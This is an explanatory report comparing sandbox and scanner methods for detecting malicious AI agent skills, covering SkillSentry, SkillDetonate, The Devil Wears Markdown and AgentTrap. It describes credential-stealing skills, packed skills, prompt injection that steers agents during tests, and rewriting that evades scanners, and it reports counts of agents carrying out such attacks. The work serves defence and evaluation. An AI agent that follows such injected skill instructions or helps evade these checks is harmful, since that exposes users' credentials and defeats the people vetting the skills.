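If an attacker picks one key at random from nine real keys and one canary, the chance of triggering an alarm is 10 per cent, assuming the alarm always fires when the canary is used. A sandbox should contain no real keys, so any key the attacker picks there is a canary.

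### SkillSentry and matched control runs

*SkillSentry* (Li, Ying and colleagues, 2026) uses control runs because a sandbox run with a skill does not show what the agent would have done without it. It also matches the decoys to each skill. The system first works out which files, operations and destinations the skill's advertised task requires. It then checks the skill's files for behaviour that might go beyond those requirements, and plans a test for each case. A language model discards any plan that the files do not support.

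For each test, SkillSentry builds two environments and uses a language model to simulate the services in them. The ordinary environment contains only what the task needs. The other, called a honey world, adds the smallest decoy that could trigger the suspected behaviour, such as a credential, a private file or a folder. If a run reveals that the behaviour also depends on something else, SkillSentry can add it and run the test again.

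The agent then performs the same task four times, with and without the skill in each environment. Let E(w, skill) be the set of completed effects in environment w when the skill is active, and E(w, no skill) the set when it is not. The effects that SkillSentry attributes to the skill are those in the first set but not in the second:

D(w) = E(w, skill) \ E(w, no skill).

Comparing D for the honey world with D for the ordinary environment shows what the decoy activated. SkillSentry reports a finding only if the effect was completed, the skill's files explain it, and it falls outside the advertised task, so touching a decoy is not enough by itself. If a required test never reaches the suspected behaviour, SkillSentry reports the case as unresolved rather than safe.

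The skill Oura Briefing was described as deleting temporary files only after the user confirmed. SkillSentry put decoy files in the clean-up folder and ran the task without confirming. The skill deleted files there, the control run did not, and a repeat gave the same result. The decoys were files rather than credentials, and they exposed the kind of destructive command that Chen and colleagues' static scanner had failed to flag.

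The case of EmotionWise, a skill that sends text to an online service and returns emotion scores, is less convincing. SkillSentry classified it as malicious because it read local files and credentials and ran two shell commands, none of which happened without the skill. But a skill that calls an online service may well need to read a key and run a command, and the case study does not identify the credentials or report that the skill sent them anywhere. A control run can show that the skill caused an action, but someone still has to judge whether the task justified it.

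Li and colleagues compared SkillSentry with seven scanner setups on three collections of skills. The table includes one of those setups, Skill Vetter running in OpenClaw, which has a language model read the whole package.

| Collection | SkillSentry: recall | SkillSentry: false positives | Skill Vetter: recall | Skill Vetter: false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmfulSkillBench (malicious only) | 99.5% | – | 89.0% | – |
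| SkillTrustBench | 96.1% | 4.2% | 97.5% | 49.5% |
| *MalSkillBench* | 94.7% | 2.3% | 98.7% | 3.9% |

SkillSentry's clearest advantage is its low false-positive rate on SkillTrustBench, where Skill Vetter flagged about half of the benign skills. The two are close on *MalSkillBench*, where Skill Vetter caught more of the malicious skills. On a sample from SkillTrustBench, SkillSentry took about 119 seconds and used 195,000 tokens per skill, compared with about 22 seconds and 4,000 tokens for Skill Vetter.

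The researchers also removed parts of the system to see what each contributed. Without guidance from the skill's files, the runs caught only 8 per cent of malicious skills on SkillTrustBench and 4 per cent on MalSkillBench, because ordinary tasks rarely met the hidden conditions. Without decoys, recall fell to 80 and 84 per cent. Without the control runs, the average false-positive rate rose from 3.2 to 10 per cent. These percentages are consistent with samples of only 25 malicious and 25 benign skills per collection. If so, the 10 per cent rate represents five false alarms among 50 benign skills. The experiment supports using decoys and reading the files first, but it gives only a rough idea of how much the control runs help.

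A single control run can also mislead, because an agent's behaviour varies from run to run. Suppose the agent opens a credentials file with probability q whether or not the skill is present. The chance that it does so in the run with the skill but not in the control is q(1 − q), which is highest when q is 0.5, at 25 per cent. If the tester runs the pair three times, the chance of this misleading result every time is at most 0.25³, or about 1.6 per cent. The problem is much smaller when the agent sends a message to an address that appears only in the skill's files, since an agent without the skill would have no way of knowing the address.

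### The weather skill in a sandbox

Two automated audits, Socket's *weather-data-fetcher* (2026) and Gen Agent Trust Hub's *weather-data-fetcher* (2026), describe a skill with the same name as the one VirusTotal found. The audited skill's script reads the .env file in OpenClaw's settings folder, sends the contents to a webhook.site address, and also prints them. Webhook.site is a public service that shows the creator of an address whatever is sent there.

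This test is invented, but the script's behaviour comes from the audits. The tester fills the .env file with three fresh canaries: a weather key (A), an AWS key (B) and a token for an office chat service (C). The sandbox has a simulated weather service that accepts A, and a recorder that accepts and decrypts all other web traffic without forwarding it. The agent's task is to find out whether it will rain in Leeds tomorrow.

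| Time | Event | Canaries involved |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0 s | The agent receives the task and loads the skill | None |
| 3.1 s | The agent runs the skill's script | None |
| 3.2 s | The script opens the .env file | A, B and C read |
| 3.5 s | The script requests a forecast from the weather service | A sent |
| 3.9 s | The script posts a message to webhook.site | A, B and C sent |
| 4.0 s | The script prints the forecast and the message | A, B and C in context |
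| 4.2 s | The framework passes the output to the model provider | A, B and C, excluded from the search |
| 6.0 s | The agent replies with an accurate forecast | None |

The search finds canary A in the request to the weather service, which is an ordinary login. It also finds all three canaries in the message to webhook.site, and B and C have nothing to do with the weather.

For the control, the tester restores the sandbox, plants new values and gives the agent the same task without the skill. The agent queries the weather service directly. It may open the .env file to look for a weather key, and if it does, the earlier read of that file would prove little. But it sends nothing to webhook.site, and the tester confirms that the script contains that address.

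The tester can conclude that the skill sends unrelated credentials to an outside address, and should reject it. The run does not establish the author's motive, and Socket's audit allows that the script may be test code. The run also does not show that anyone would have used the keys, because the recorder kept them in the sandbox. If B had been a live canary and the tester had let the message through, a later call to AWS from an unfamiliar address could have shown that someone had used it.

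If the script had encrypted the file's contents first, the search would have found only A in the request to the weather service. The log would still show the script opening the .env file and then sending an unreadable message to an address it did not need for a weather report. That would be reason enough not to install the skill, but the tester could not say for certain what the message contained.

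## A detonation system in detail: SkillDetonate

SkillDetonate, the sandbox system that Ji and colleagues built, runs a skill in a single agent session and classifies it as malicious or safe based on the system calls the run produces. The agent's own opinion of the skill does not affect the verdict. The system tracks where data goes instead of searching for a planted string, because a search finds nothing once a script has encrypted the string.

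Researchers ran marketplace software to judge it long before agent skills existed. *Beyond Maliciousness* (2026) cites Hulk, which in 2014 tested 48,332 browser extensions on web pages that adapted to each extension, and SkillExplorer, which tested 30,801 voice-assistant skills in 2020. Agent skills are harder to test this way because some of a skill's instructions may not exist when the run begins, and because stolen data may pass through a language model, where a system-call monitor cannot follow it.

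### The sandbox and its data markers

SkillDetonate runs the skill in a Docker container, using the unmodified open-source programming agent OpenCode with a DeepSeek model. A tester can switch to a different agent by editing one block of the file that defines the container, which is useful because another model may follow instructions that DeepSeek ignores.

Two layers beneath the agent collect the evidence. One is a virtual file system built with FUSE, a Linux mechanism that lets an ordinary program handle requests for files. Whenever the agent or a script tries to open a file, this layer responds in one of three ways:

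- For a file in the skill's own folder, including one created during the run, it returns the real contents.
- For a sensitive file elsewhere, such as an SSH key or an .env file, it returns a data marker, which is a unique label like #data1, and records which file the marker stands for. The tester decides in advance which files count as sensitive.
- For anything else, it reports that the file does not exist.

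A data marker only makes data traceable within the run. Unlike a canary credential, it doesn't look like a secret that a thief might take away and use. This makes the test less realistic. A script that needs a key's name and value gets a short label instead, and it may stop with an error before it reaches the harmful step. A hostile skill could also detect the label, or detect that the computer seems to have few files, and then do nothing harmful during the test.

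The other layer uses eBPF, a feature of the Linux kernel (the core of the operating system). eBPF runs small monitoring programs whenever a chosen event occurs, without changing the kernel or the software being observed. SkillDetonate uses it to record when a running program reads or writes data or starts another program. The container connects directly to the internet, which is a hazard, and SkillDetonate does not decrypt the traffic.

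### Closure lift

Some malicious skills are packed, meaning that the supplied instruction file is harmless and the malicious instructions appear only after the agent runs one of the skill's scripts. A sandbox that gave the agent only the original files might never test those instructions.

Ji and colleagues therefore test the skill's closure, meaning the files that arrive with the skill and every file the skill creates in its own folder during the run. SkillDetonate identifies files by inode, the file system's internal record for a file, so it still counts a file as the skill's own when one process creates it and another reads it.

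Closure lift applies this definition. When a process writes a file in the skill's folder with an extension typical of written instructions, such as .md, SkillDetonate passes the file to the agent in the same session. The agent treats the contents as if they had come with the skill. Closure lift isn't needed for instructions that a script prints, because the framework already passes printed output to the model.

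Closure lift may show the agent a file that a user's agent would never have opened. A finding that depends on such a file shows what the skill contains, but it is weaker evidence of what would happen on a user's computer.

### Taint tracking on three planes

SkillDetonate tracks marked data in three places, which Ji and colleagues call planes.

The first plane consists of files and processes. SkillDetonate uses the eBPF records to build a graph linking each process to the files it reads and writes. If a process reads a marked file, SkillDetonate also marks every file the process writes afterwards, along with its network connections. Marking doesn't depend on the files' contents, so the mark survives compression and encryption.

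This rule is coarse. If a backup script reads a credentials file and then logs the date and time, the log is marked even though it contains nothing secret. But the coarseness helps against hostile code, where Cavallaro and colleagues expected taint tracking to struggle. A script cannot remove the mark by rearranging data internally, because everything it writes after reading the file is marked.

The coarseness also limits what a finding proves. If the weather skill in the earlier test had encrypted the .env file, SkillDetonate would have reported a theft because a process had read the file and then contacted webhook.site. That sequence doesn't prove that the message contained the keys. A canary found in decrypted traffic is stronger evidence.

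The second plane consists of values inside a process. SkillDetonate attaches labels to pieces of text and sequences of bytes, and a value computed from a labelled one inherits its label. SkillDetonate can therefore track a secret that a script reads, encodes and sends without saving it to a file in between.

The third plane is the model's context, where neither of these methods works. A monitor cannot follow a key through a language model's calculations, but it can search the model's output for a marker. The model receives #data1 instead of the key, so if it later writes a command containing #data1, the data must have come from the sensitive file. This method depends on the model copying the marker exactly. If the model altered it, a search would miss it, just as it would miss an altered canary. Ji and colleagues therefore go too far when they conclude that a skill cannot use the model to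 conceal where data came from.

### Two policies and a verdict

SkillDetonate checks what it recorded against two policies. Under the confidentiality policy, data from a sensitive file may reach an outside address only if that address is on a list of trusted destinations. Under the integrity policy, once the agent has read the skill, anything it writes on the skill's behalf must go into approved folders, such as the skill's own. The integrity policy also forbids installing, downloading or running a program from an untrusted source.

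SkillDetonate's verdicts depend on the tester's lists of sensitive files, trusted addresses and approved folders. If a weather skill's own key is in a sensitive file and the weather service is not on the trusted list, SkillDetonate will report an ordinary login as a theft. Adding the service to the trusted list removes the false alarm, but a thief with an account at that service could then receive stolen data without breaking the policy.

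In an invented example, a weather skill tells the agent to read the AWS credentials file and pass the contents to a setup script. The script encodes the contents and saves them in a file. A second script encrypts that file and sends it to an unfamiliar address.

| Event | How SkillDetonate keeps track |
|---|---|
| The agent opens the AWS credentials file | The virtual file system returns #data1 and records which file it stands for |
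| The contents enter the model's context | The model receives only the marker |
| The model runs the setup script and passes it #data1 | The marker in the command connects the script to the credentials file |
| The script encodes the value and saves it | The encoded value inherits the label, and the new file becomes marked |
| The second script reads the file, encrypts it and sends it | The graph links the marked file to the script, and the script to the outside address |
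| The address is not on the trusted list | The confidentiality policy reports a violation, and the verdict is malicious |

The message that leaves the container contains nothing resembling #data1, so searching the traffic for it would have found no match. The real AWS key was never in the sandbox.

### Tests on synthetic attacks

Ji and colleagues tested SkillDetonate on 150 malicious skills from *SkillJect* (2026), a project that automatically inserts attacks into real skills. They left out attacks that rely on social engineering, and tested each remaining skill in three forms meant to behave the same: the original, a version rewritten to look different, and a packed version.

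The SkillDetonate paper compares the system with Cisco's scanner and with simply asking the same agent and model whether each skill was malicious. The table also includes one test on real malicious skills and one on benign skills.

| Skills tested | SkillDetonate | Cisco's scanner | Agent asked for its opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Synthetic attacks detected** | | | |
| Original | 98.0% | 64.0% | 55.3% |
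| Rewritten | 96.7% | 5.3% | 52.0% |
| Packed | 95.3% | 24.0% | 78.7% |
| Altered by VulMask | 89.3% | 84.7% | 38.0% |
| **Real malicious skills detected** | | | |
| Original | 87.6% | 98.6% | 84.1% |
| Rewritten | 83.8% | 10.1% | 79.4% |
| Packed | 90.5% | 9.6% | 56.6% |
| **Benign skills wrongly flagged** | | | |
| Original | 2% | 2% | 0% |
| Rewritten | 4% | 2% | 4% |
| Packed | 0% | 30% | 38% |

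SkillDetonate detected 435 of 450 synthetic attacks (96.7 per cent) across the first three forms. The fourth form was made with VulMask, other researchers' method for disguising skills, and SkillDetonate detected 134 of those 150 attacks. The paper also gives an average of 94.8 per cent across all four forms, or 569 of 600 attacks.

The VulMask result is useful because Ji and colleagues had not designed their system with that method in mind. But it is weak evidence of an advantage over scanning, because Cisco's scanner caught 127 of the same 150 skills, seven fewer than SkillDetonate. The scanner also did better on these skills than on the originals. The disguise seems to have made them easier for it to spot.

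The paper's introduction wrongly says that SkillDetonate detects 31 per cent more than the best static scanner and 62 per cent more than the agent. Those figures are the scanner's and the agent's own detection rates, averaged over the first three forms. SkillDetonate's rate is about 66 and 35 percentage points higher, respectively.

### How uncertain the false-positive rate is

SkillDetonate's false-positive rate averaged 2 per cent on 150 benign skills. These appear to be 50 skills, each in original, rewritten and packed form. Ji and colleagues give only the total, but altered versions expanded their malicious set from 150 to 450 in the same way, and every false-positive rate they report for a single form is a multiple of 2 per cent, or one skill in 50. If there were 50 skills in each form, SkillDetonate raised one false alarm on the original skills, two on the rewritten ones and none on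 the packed ones.

Three false alarms are too few to estimate the false-alarm rate precisely. If the 150 tests were independent, the 95 per cent confidence interval would be about 0.7 to 5.7 per cent. But three versions of one skill do the same job and are likely to produce similar results. The 50 originals alone produced one false alarm, which gives a wider interval of 0.4 to 10.5 per cent. In the earlier example with 9,980 benign skills, that range means anywhere from about 40 to more than 1,000 false alarms.

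The 50 benign skills may be a subset of the 100 listed in *SkillJect*, or may come from an earlier release. They do jobs such as searching for papers, processing data and reviewing code, few of which require sending a credential anywhere. Credential managers, which set off false alarms in Liu and colleagues' sandbox, would be a harder test.

SkillDetonate's lower average false-positive rate also comes entirely from the packed skills. On the original benign skills, SkillDetonate and Cisco's scanner each flagged one in 50, and the agent flagged none. The scanner flagged 30 per cent of the packed benign skills and the agent flagged 38 per cent, probably because a skill that unpacks itself looks suspicious. If few honest authors pack their skills, users would see little of this benefit.

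### Tests on real malicious skills

To test SkillDetonate on real attacks, Ji and colleagues started with the 703 malicious skills that *MalSkillBench* had collected from ClawHub. They kept the 622 that run on Linux, have an effect that shows up in system calls, and work in a single sandbox without outside help. SkillDetonate detected 87.3 per cent of these, averaged over the three forms.

The researchers attribute the exclusions to engineering reasons and regard 87.3 per cent as a lower bound on the system's recall. Recall on the full collection could be lower, however, because they removed skills that their sandbox could not test properly. SkillDetonate detected about 545 of the 622 originals tested. Its recall on the full collection would be 78 per cent if it missed all 81 excluded originals and 89 per cent if it detected them all.

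SkillDetonate may be unable to detect some of the excluded skills. *MalSkillBench* classifies 12 of the 703 as attacks on the agent itself, for example by replacing its goals or overriding its instructions. One rewrites the agent's prompt to make the agent collect other agents' prompts and spread a fictitious "protocol". An attack that changes only what the agent tells the user breaks neither policy, because it leaks no secret and changes no forbidden file.

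The collection also lacks variety. *MalSkillBench* reports that 86.3 per cent of the 703 skills use the same trick: the skill claims to need another program and has the user or agent install it. Two accounts published 81 per cent of them. The 87.3 per cent therefore mostly measures how well SkillDetonate detects one kind of attack, and SkillDetonate could do better or worse on a more varied collection. The test contained no benign skills, so it gives no false-positive rate.

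### What happens to scanners when a skill's appearance changes

Cisco's scanner did better than SkillDetonate on the unaltered real skills, 98.6 per cent to 87.6. After rewriting that changed the skills' appearance but was meant to preserve their behaviour, the scanner's rate fell to 10.1 per cent and SkillDetonate's to 83.8.

Ji and colleagues label the scanner "static" in this comparison, but its language-model stage was probably switched on, because it used 5,600 tokens per skill and a scan by fixed rules would use none. When *MalSkillBench* tested the same scanner on the full collection of 703, the scanner caught 98.2 per cent with the language model and, based on the published differences, an estimated 14 to 23 per cent without it. If the language model was on in Ji and colleagues' comparison, it did not protect the scanner from a change in the skills' appearance.

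Other scanners show the same effect. In a separate experiment, Ji and colleagues altered 1,613 malicious skills from ClawHub's archive and tested them against eight scanners. After packing, every scanner missed at least 90 per cent of the skills it had originally flagged. After rewriting, most of the static scanners missed more than 80 per cent. In tests with Codex and Claude Code, the same alterations did not measurably reduce how well skills worked.

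But the comparison between SkillDetonate and the scanners is uneven. The researchers could read the scanners' rules and used them to guide how they rewrote the skills. In the comparison with SkillDetonate, they targeted Cisco's scanner. They did not alter the skills to evade SkillDetonate, for instance by making them look for data markers. The results show that a scanner can fail badly against an attacker who has studied it, but not how well SkillDetonate would detect skills designed to evade it.

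Reading a skill with a language model also worked better than the scanner's results suggest. On the rewritten real skills, the agent that only gave its opinion detected 79.4 per cent, about four points fewer than SkillDetonate. On the packed skills, whose instructions could not be read until something ran, it detected 56.6 per cent, compared with SkillDetonate's 90.5.

### What taint tracking and closure lift contribute

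Ji and colleagues measured what taint tracking and closure lift each contribute to the system by removing them one at a time and repeating the test on the synthetic attacks and benign skills.

| Version | Original detected | Rewritten detected | Packed detected | Average false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete system | 98.0% | 96.7% | 95.3% | 2.0% |
| Without taint tracking | 99.3% | 92.0% | 96.0% | 16.0% |
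| Without closure lift | 98.0% | 96.0% | 30.0% | 0.7% |

Taint tracking reduces SkillDetonate's false alarms but hardly affects how many attacks it catches. Without taint tracking, the system relies on suspicious endpoints alone, so it cannot distinguish a benign skill that opens a sensitive file or a network connection from one that sends the file out. False alarms then rise from 3 to 24 in 150, or from 1 to 10 in 50 among the original skills alone. Both differences are too large to attribute to chance.

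Those ten skills are a fifth of the benign originals, so behaviour that looks suspicious in isolation is common even in a collection that seems to contain few skills that handle credentials.

Closure lift matters only for packed skills, where removing it cuts detection from 95.3 to 30.0 per cent. It may also explain why SkillDetonate detected more of the packed versions than of the originals in the test on real skills. The agent may be more likely to follow instructions that SkillDetonate gives it than instructions it finds on its own, though the difference could also be due to chance.

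The average false-positive rate without closure lift was lower, at 0.7 per cent, but this reflects one false alarm instead of three. The difference is too small to show that closure lift causes false alarms.

### Cost

SkillDetonate takes 153 seconds and uses 14,100 tokens per skill, compared with 21 seconds and 5,600 tokens for Cisco's scanner and 38 seconds and 2,600 tokens for the agent that only gives its opinion. Ji and colleagues consider two and a half minutes acceptable for a check that runs once before installation, which is reasonable for a user who installs a few skills. But each new version of a skill needs a new test, because a verdict applies only to the version tested.

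### Why SkillDetonate misses attacks

SkillDetonate missed about 77 of the 622 real skills in their original form. Ji and colleagues sorted all the misses on real skills by cause:

- In most cases, the agent read the malicious instruction but did not carry it out.
- Some skills needed something the sandbox lacked, such as a working server, an access key or an account. When it was missing, they did nothing and gave no error.
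- A few runs exceeded the limit of 900 seconds per skill.

More time would deal with the third cause, and simulated services would deal with part of the second. The first is the hardest to address, and Help Net Security's *Malicious AI agent skills can slip past the scanners* describes it as the system's basic limit. An attacker can also exploit it by using prompt injection to steer the agent away from the harmful step during a test. The researchers suggest forced execution as the remedy.

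SkillDetonate's design is partly responsible, although Ji and colleagues attribute the first cause to the nature of natural language and say that none of the three is a design flaw. SkillDetonate ignores the agent's transcript, so it may return a verdict of safe even if the agent refused to send the user's keys to a stranger and explained why.

Other systems use such refusals. *The Devil Wears Markdown* describes a sandbox that records both the actions an agent blocked and those it completed, then checks whether a suspicious instruction came from the skill's files or from the agent's own description of them. *MalSkillBench* accepts a synthetic prompt injection as a working sample if the agent recognises and refuses it.

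Using the transcript would bring back the agent's judgement, which SkillDetonate excludes because a skill's text can manipulate it. The agent that gave its opinion also wrongly flagged 38 per cent of the packed benign skills. A tester could avoid both problems by examining a skill by hand if the agent refuses, but judging it malicious only from its recorded behaviour.

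## Experiments that compare scanners with sandbox evidence

SkillDetonate ignores its agent's refusals, but *The Devil Wears Markdown* describes a system that uses refusals as evidence. The paper also measures how much a sandbox run adds to what a language model can work out from a skill's files.

### Adding sandbox evidence while keeping the same judge

The researchers collected 400 malicious and 300 benign skills. They used 560 to tune the tools and kept 80 malicious and 60 benign skills for the final test. They first ran three open-source scanners: Cisco's scanner, Microsoft's OSS-Detect-Backdoor, and YARA, a program that searches files for patterns. They then gave the skills to a reasoning system built on open language models from Alibaba's Qwen family. The system always received the text of the skill, and the conditions differed only in whether it also received findings from a static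 scan, records from a sandbox run, or both.

The results include F1, a figure between 0 and 1 that combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

F1 is high only if both precision and recall are high. The last row of the table is a simple baseline calculated for this report.

| | Malicious flagged (of 80) | Benign flagged (of 60) | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Scanners** | | | |
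| OSS-Detect-Backdoor | 26 | 17 | 0.42 |
| YARA | 73 | 49 | 0.72 |
| Cisco's scanner | 73 | 33 | 0.79 |
| Cisco's scanner with a language model | 68 | 40 | 0.72 |
| **Reasoning system** | | | |
| Skill text only | 54 | 21 | 0.70 |
| Text and static findings | 28 | 3 | 0.50 |
| Text and sandbox evidence | 63 | 5 | 0.85 |
| Text and both | 68 | 5 | 0.89 |
| **Flagging every skill** | 80 | 60 | 0.73 |

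Cisco's scanner had a recall of 91 per cent with 33 false alarms. With its language-model stage switched on, recall fell to 85 per cent and false alarms rose to 40. The language model was small, with 8 billion parameters, and the two versions also used different decision rules. Without the model, the researchers treated a single alert as a malicious verdict, and with it, they used the scanner's own verdict. The comparison therefore does not show that language models make scanners worse.

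Flagging all 140 skills would give an F1 of 0.73, slightly higher than YARA or Cisco's scanner with the language model scored. When more than half of the skills are malicious, as here, flagging too many lowers F1 only modestly. Even the best version of the reasoning system wrongly flagged 5 of 60 benign skills. At the same error rates, in a marketplace of 1,000 skills of which 20 were malicious, it would catch about 17 and wrongly flag about 82, for a precision of 17 per cent.

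False-positive rates also vary greatly between studies. Ji and colleagues found that Cisco's scanner flagged one of 50 unaltered benign skills, while in this study it flagged more than half of the benign skills. The two studies used different benign skills and may have required different numbers of alerts for a verdict.

Comparing the reasoning system's results with different evidence is more informative. Sandbox evidence raised F1 from 0.70 to 0.85, because the system caught nine more malicious skills and raised 16 fewer false alarms. Static findings alone made the system flag too few skills, and it missed 52 of the 80 malicious ones. Adding static findings to the sandbox evidence raised F1 to 0.89, with five extra detections and no losses. If static findings made no difference, five changes would all go in the same direction about 6 per cent of the time, so this last gain may be due to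 chance.

Some of the benefit of sandbox evidence may come from the sandbox agent's opinions rather than from running the skill. The agent was Claude Opus 4.8, possibly a better judge than the Qwen models that received the evidence. That evidence included Opus's written remarks about steps it considered dangerous, along with records of what the skill did. To separate the two effects, the researchers would need a condition in which Opus reads the files and comments on them but runs nothing.

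### Cautious execution

The sandbox agent is prompted to treat the skill's instructions as untrusted. It makes up harmless inputs and runs safe local steps, such as setup checks, dry runs and tests. It skips any step that would use real credentials, send data out, run unknown remote code or make a lasting change to the computer. For each skipped step, it writes down the command or instruction and why it skipped it. Meanwhile, the sandbox records system calls, network traffic and file changes.

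A fixed set of rules turns this record into a score. A suspicious pattern starts with 40, 70 or 100 points for low, medium or high severity. The system multiplies those points by a factor that depends on the quality of the evidence, then applies a minimum or maximum where one exists.

| Evidence | Factor | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| The agent mentions a danger, but nothing in the skill's files supports it | 0.45 | At most 25 |
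| Unexecuted step with too little support in the files | 0.55 | At most 30 |
| Unexecuted step traced to the skill's files | 0.70 | None |
| Clearly dangerous step traced to the files and skipped | 0.85 | At least 85 |
| Step observed in the sandbox | 1.00 | None |
| Observed step confirmed by several independent records | 1.15 | None |

The score for the whole skill is

min(100, highest pattern score + 0.1 × sum of the other pattern scores + bonus),

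where the bonus is 0, 5, 10 or 15 points, depending on how many independent groups of evidence there are. The system drops the bonus once it has directly observed malicious behaviour. A score of 35 or more counts as malicious.

Suppose a skill tells the agent to send the .env file to an outside address. The severity is high and the agent skips the step, so this instruction scores 100 × 0.85 = 85. The skill also contains a medium-severity setup command. The system traces the command to the files, but the agent does not run it, so it scores 70 × 0.70 = 49. The total is 85 + 0.1 × 49 = 89.9 before any bonus, far above the threshold. If the agent had sent the file, the score would have been 100.

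Evidence from a skipped step is weaker than the difference between 85 and 100 suggests. A skipped step shows that the skill's files contain a request, which a careful reader could also have found. It does not show that the command works, that the server exists or what data would have left the computer. The agent may also have misunderstood, for example by treating an attack quoted in a security manual as an instruction. Skipping a download also hides what the downloaded program would have done.

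Taken literally, the rules can rank the two kinds of evidence in the wrong order. A medium-severity step that qualifies as clearly dangerous scores 85 if the agent skips it, because of the minimum score, but 70 if the agent carries it out. The researchers call the score a heuristic rather than a probability, and did not test how the results change with different factors or limits.

Cautious execution still has two practical advantages. Most of SkillDetonate's misses were skills whose harmful instructions the agent read but did not follow, and a record of skipped steps flags many of these skills. Cautious execution also makes the test less dangerous to run.

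The reasoning system can judge a skill malicious despite a low sandbox score. A benign skill called research-lookup installs a vendor's tool by downloading a script and running it immediately, and sends an access key to the service that issued it. Its sandbox score was 27.5, below the threshold, but the final verdict was malicious with a score of 92. The same report described the installation both as a harmless setup step and as remote code execution. All five of the complete system's false alarms also occurred without the static findings, so the scan did not cause them.

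The researchers ran each skill once, so they did not measure how much the results vary between runs. Chen, Zhang and colleagues ran every test condition three times in their study of credential leaks to account for such variation.

### Test skills that researchers verified by running them

Half of the malicious skills in that experiment's full collection came from *MalSkillBench*. Most skills in that benchmark are synthetic, and its creators checked them by running them:

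1. A language-model agent chooses a combination of attack method, harmful behaviour and hiding place. There are 108 combinations.
2. It takes an attack pattern from known malicious software packages or collections of prompt injections, and inserts it into a benign skill.
3. A coding agent loads the skill in a container while monitors record system calls and file changes.
4. The skill enters the benchmark if the record matches the behaviour it is supposed to have and a language model agrees. Otherwise it goes back to the first agent with an explanation of what failed.

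This process produced 3,214 skills, to which the researchers added 703 from public sources and 27 from the test files of existing tools. They also collected 4,000 benign skills. Verification prevents a tool from being penalized for missing an attack that could never have worked, which is a problem when researchers write and label attacks without testing them.

But verification also favours sandboxes. Of the skills that attacked through code, 94.5 per cent passed the check, compared with 75.8 per cent of those that used prompt injection. The benchmark leaves out any attack that did not work in the researchers' sandbox, even if it would have worked with another model. A similar sandbox is therefore tested on a collection that already excludes many of the attacks it would probably miss.

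The creators tested 12 detection tools, and the best skill-specific tool reached an F1 of 88.6 per cent. The best detector of code attacks caught 98.4 per cent of them but did far worse on prompt injections and attacks on the agent itself. Some tools designed for other purposes were useless on skills, and one flagged 3,979 of the 4,000 benign skills.

The choice of malicious skills can reverse the ranking of tools. VirusTotal, which combines the verdicts of many antivirus programs, ranked first on the 703 skills from public sources but near the bottom on the whole benchmark. Its recall differed by 66 percentage points depending on the sample. Most of the public skills come from a single campaign, so a tool that recognises that campaign scores very well on them.

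Li and colleagues found a smaller effect with SkillSentry. Its average F1 was 96 per cent in the standard test, 93 per cent on harmful skills altered to avoid detection, and 86 per cent when the harmful behaviour came from an injection into a benign skill.

### Attack types that static analysis catches

Recall also varies widely between kinds of attack, which a single figure doesn't show. Chen and colleagues divided their 266 malicious skills into 16 types. Their static scanner caught 62 per cent overall and raised about 96 false alarms on 2,000 benign skills. In their sandbox runs with canary credentials, they counted how often the model's output contained a warning word such as "malicious" or "credential". The table shows seven types that attack through code.

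| Attack type | Static scanner flagged | Claude Opus 4.6 gave a warning | Canaries leaked by Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data theft | 26 of 28 | 83% | 1 |
| Payload hidden in other data | 26 of 28 | 56% | 2 |
| Payload disguised with RSA arithmetic | 25 of 28 | 84% | 0 |
| Dangerous command in plain text | 24 of 29 | 32% | 5 |
| Encoded payload | 13 of 29 | 63% | 2 |
| Binary program | 8 of 19 | 84% | 0 |
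| Script downloaded from elsewhere | 8 of 29 | 53% | 0 |

The scanner does well when an attack leaves unusual material in the files. A complete path from a credentials file to a network request is rare in benign code, and disguised data has unusual statistics. The scanner has trouble when the files contain little to examine, as with a skill that downloads its harmful script. Such a skill contains only an address and an ordinary download command, which many benign installers also contain.

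The scanner also caught 7 of 11 skills that install a permanent backdoor but only 2 of 9 that alter the computer's settings, for example to make a familiar command run the attacker's program. A file-change monitor could record both kinds of attack if they ran.

The canary results are a reason not to rely on one clean run. Gemini leaked a canary only once across the 28 data-theft skills, whereas the scanner flagged 26 of them. Some of those runs may be among the 30 that failed because the sandbox had no network access. The zero in the last row is also not evidence about downloaded scripts, because the agent could not fetch them.

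Claude warned about encoded payloads, binary programs and downloaded scripts more often than the scanner detected them, so the two methods partly make up for each other's weaknesses. The measure is loose, though, because a model can mention a credential without recognising an attack, and Claude refused outright in only about 11 per cent of its runs. Chen and colleagues describe the comparison of models as preliminary.

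### The same attacks with different agents

AgentTrap shows the effect of the model more clearly. Zhuang and colleagues gave several agents the same 91 malicious and 50 benign tasks. Each task starts with an ordinary request, such as drafting an email, and an installed skill that may contain an attack. Ten of the malicious tasks use real skills from ClawHub, and the researchers made the other 81 by adding attacks to popular skills. They decided in advance what evidence would count as a successful attack in each case.

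Zhuang and colleagues scanned the skills before running any agent. The best scanner from outside the project, SkillScan with a language model, flagged 50 of the 91 malicious packages and 4 of the 50 benign ones. Cisco's static scanner flagged 26 malicious packages, a much smaller share than it caught in *The Devil Wears Markdown*, and VirusTotal flagged none. The researchers think VirusTotal failed because antivirus signatures match known files, addresses and byte patterns, while these attacks are in the wording and workflow of a skill.

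A cheap model that only read the files did much better than the outside scanners. The researchers had GPT-5.4-mini review the files with a prompt they wrote, and it flagged 80 of the 91 malicious packages and only 2 of the benign ones. They also wrote most of the attacks, so the prompt may suit this collection unusually well.

The researchers then ran the tasks in two settings. In the plain setting, the model had a few basic tools and no framework. In the other, a framework such as Claude Code or Codex chose the actions, and the same controlled sandbox carried them out.

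| Model | Setting | Attack succeeded | Refused or blocked | Attack not reached, or no sign of it | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Plain | 17 | 30 | 42 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Code | 33 | 56 | 0 | 2 |
| Claude Haiku | Plain | 27 | 1 | 7 | 56 |
| Claude Haiku | Claude Code | 72 | 3 | 15 | 1 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | Plain | 43 | 0 | 48 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | Codex | 64 | 2 | 25 | 0 |
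| GPT-5.3 Codex | Plain | 55 | 0 | 36 | 0 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | Codex | 54 | 2 | 31 | 4 |

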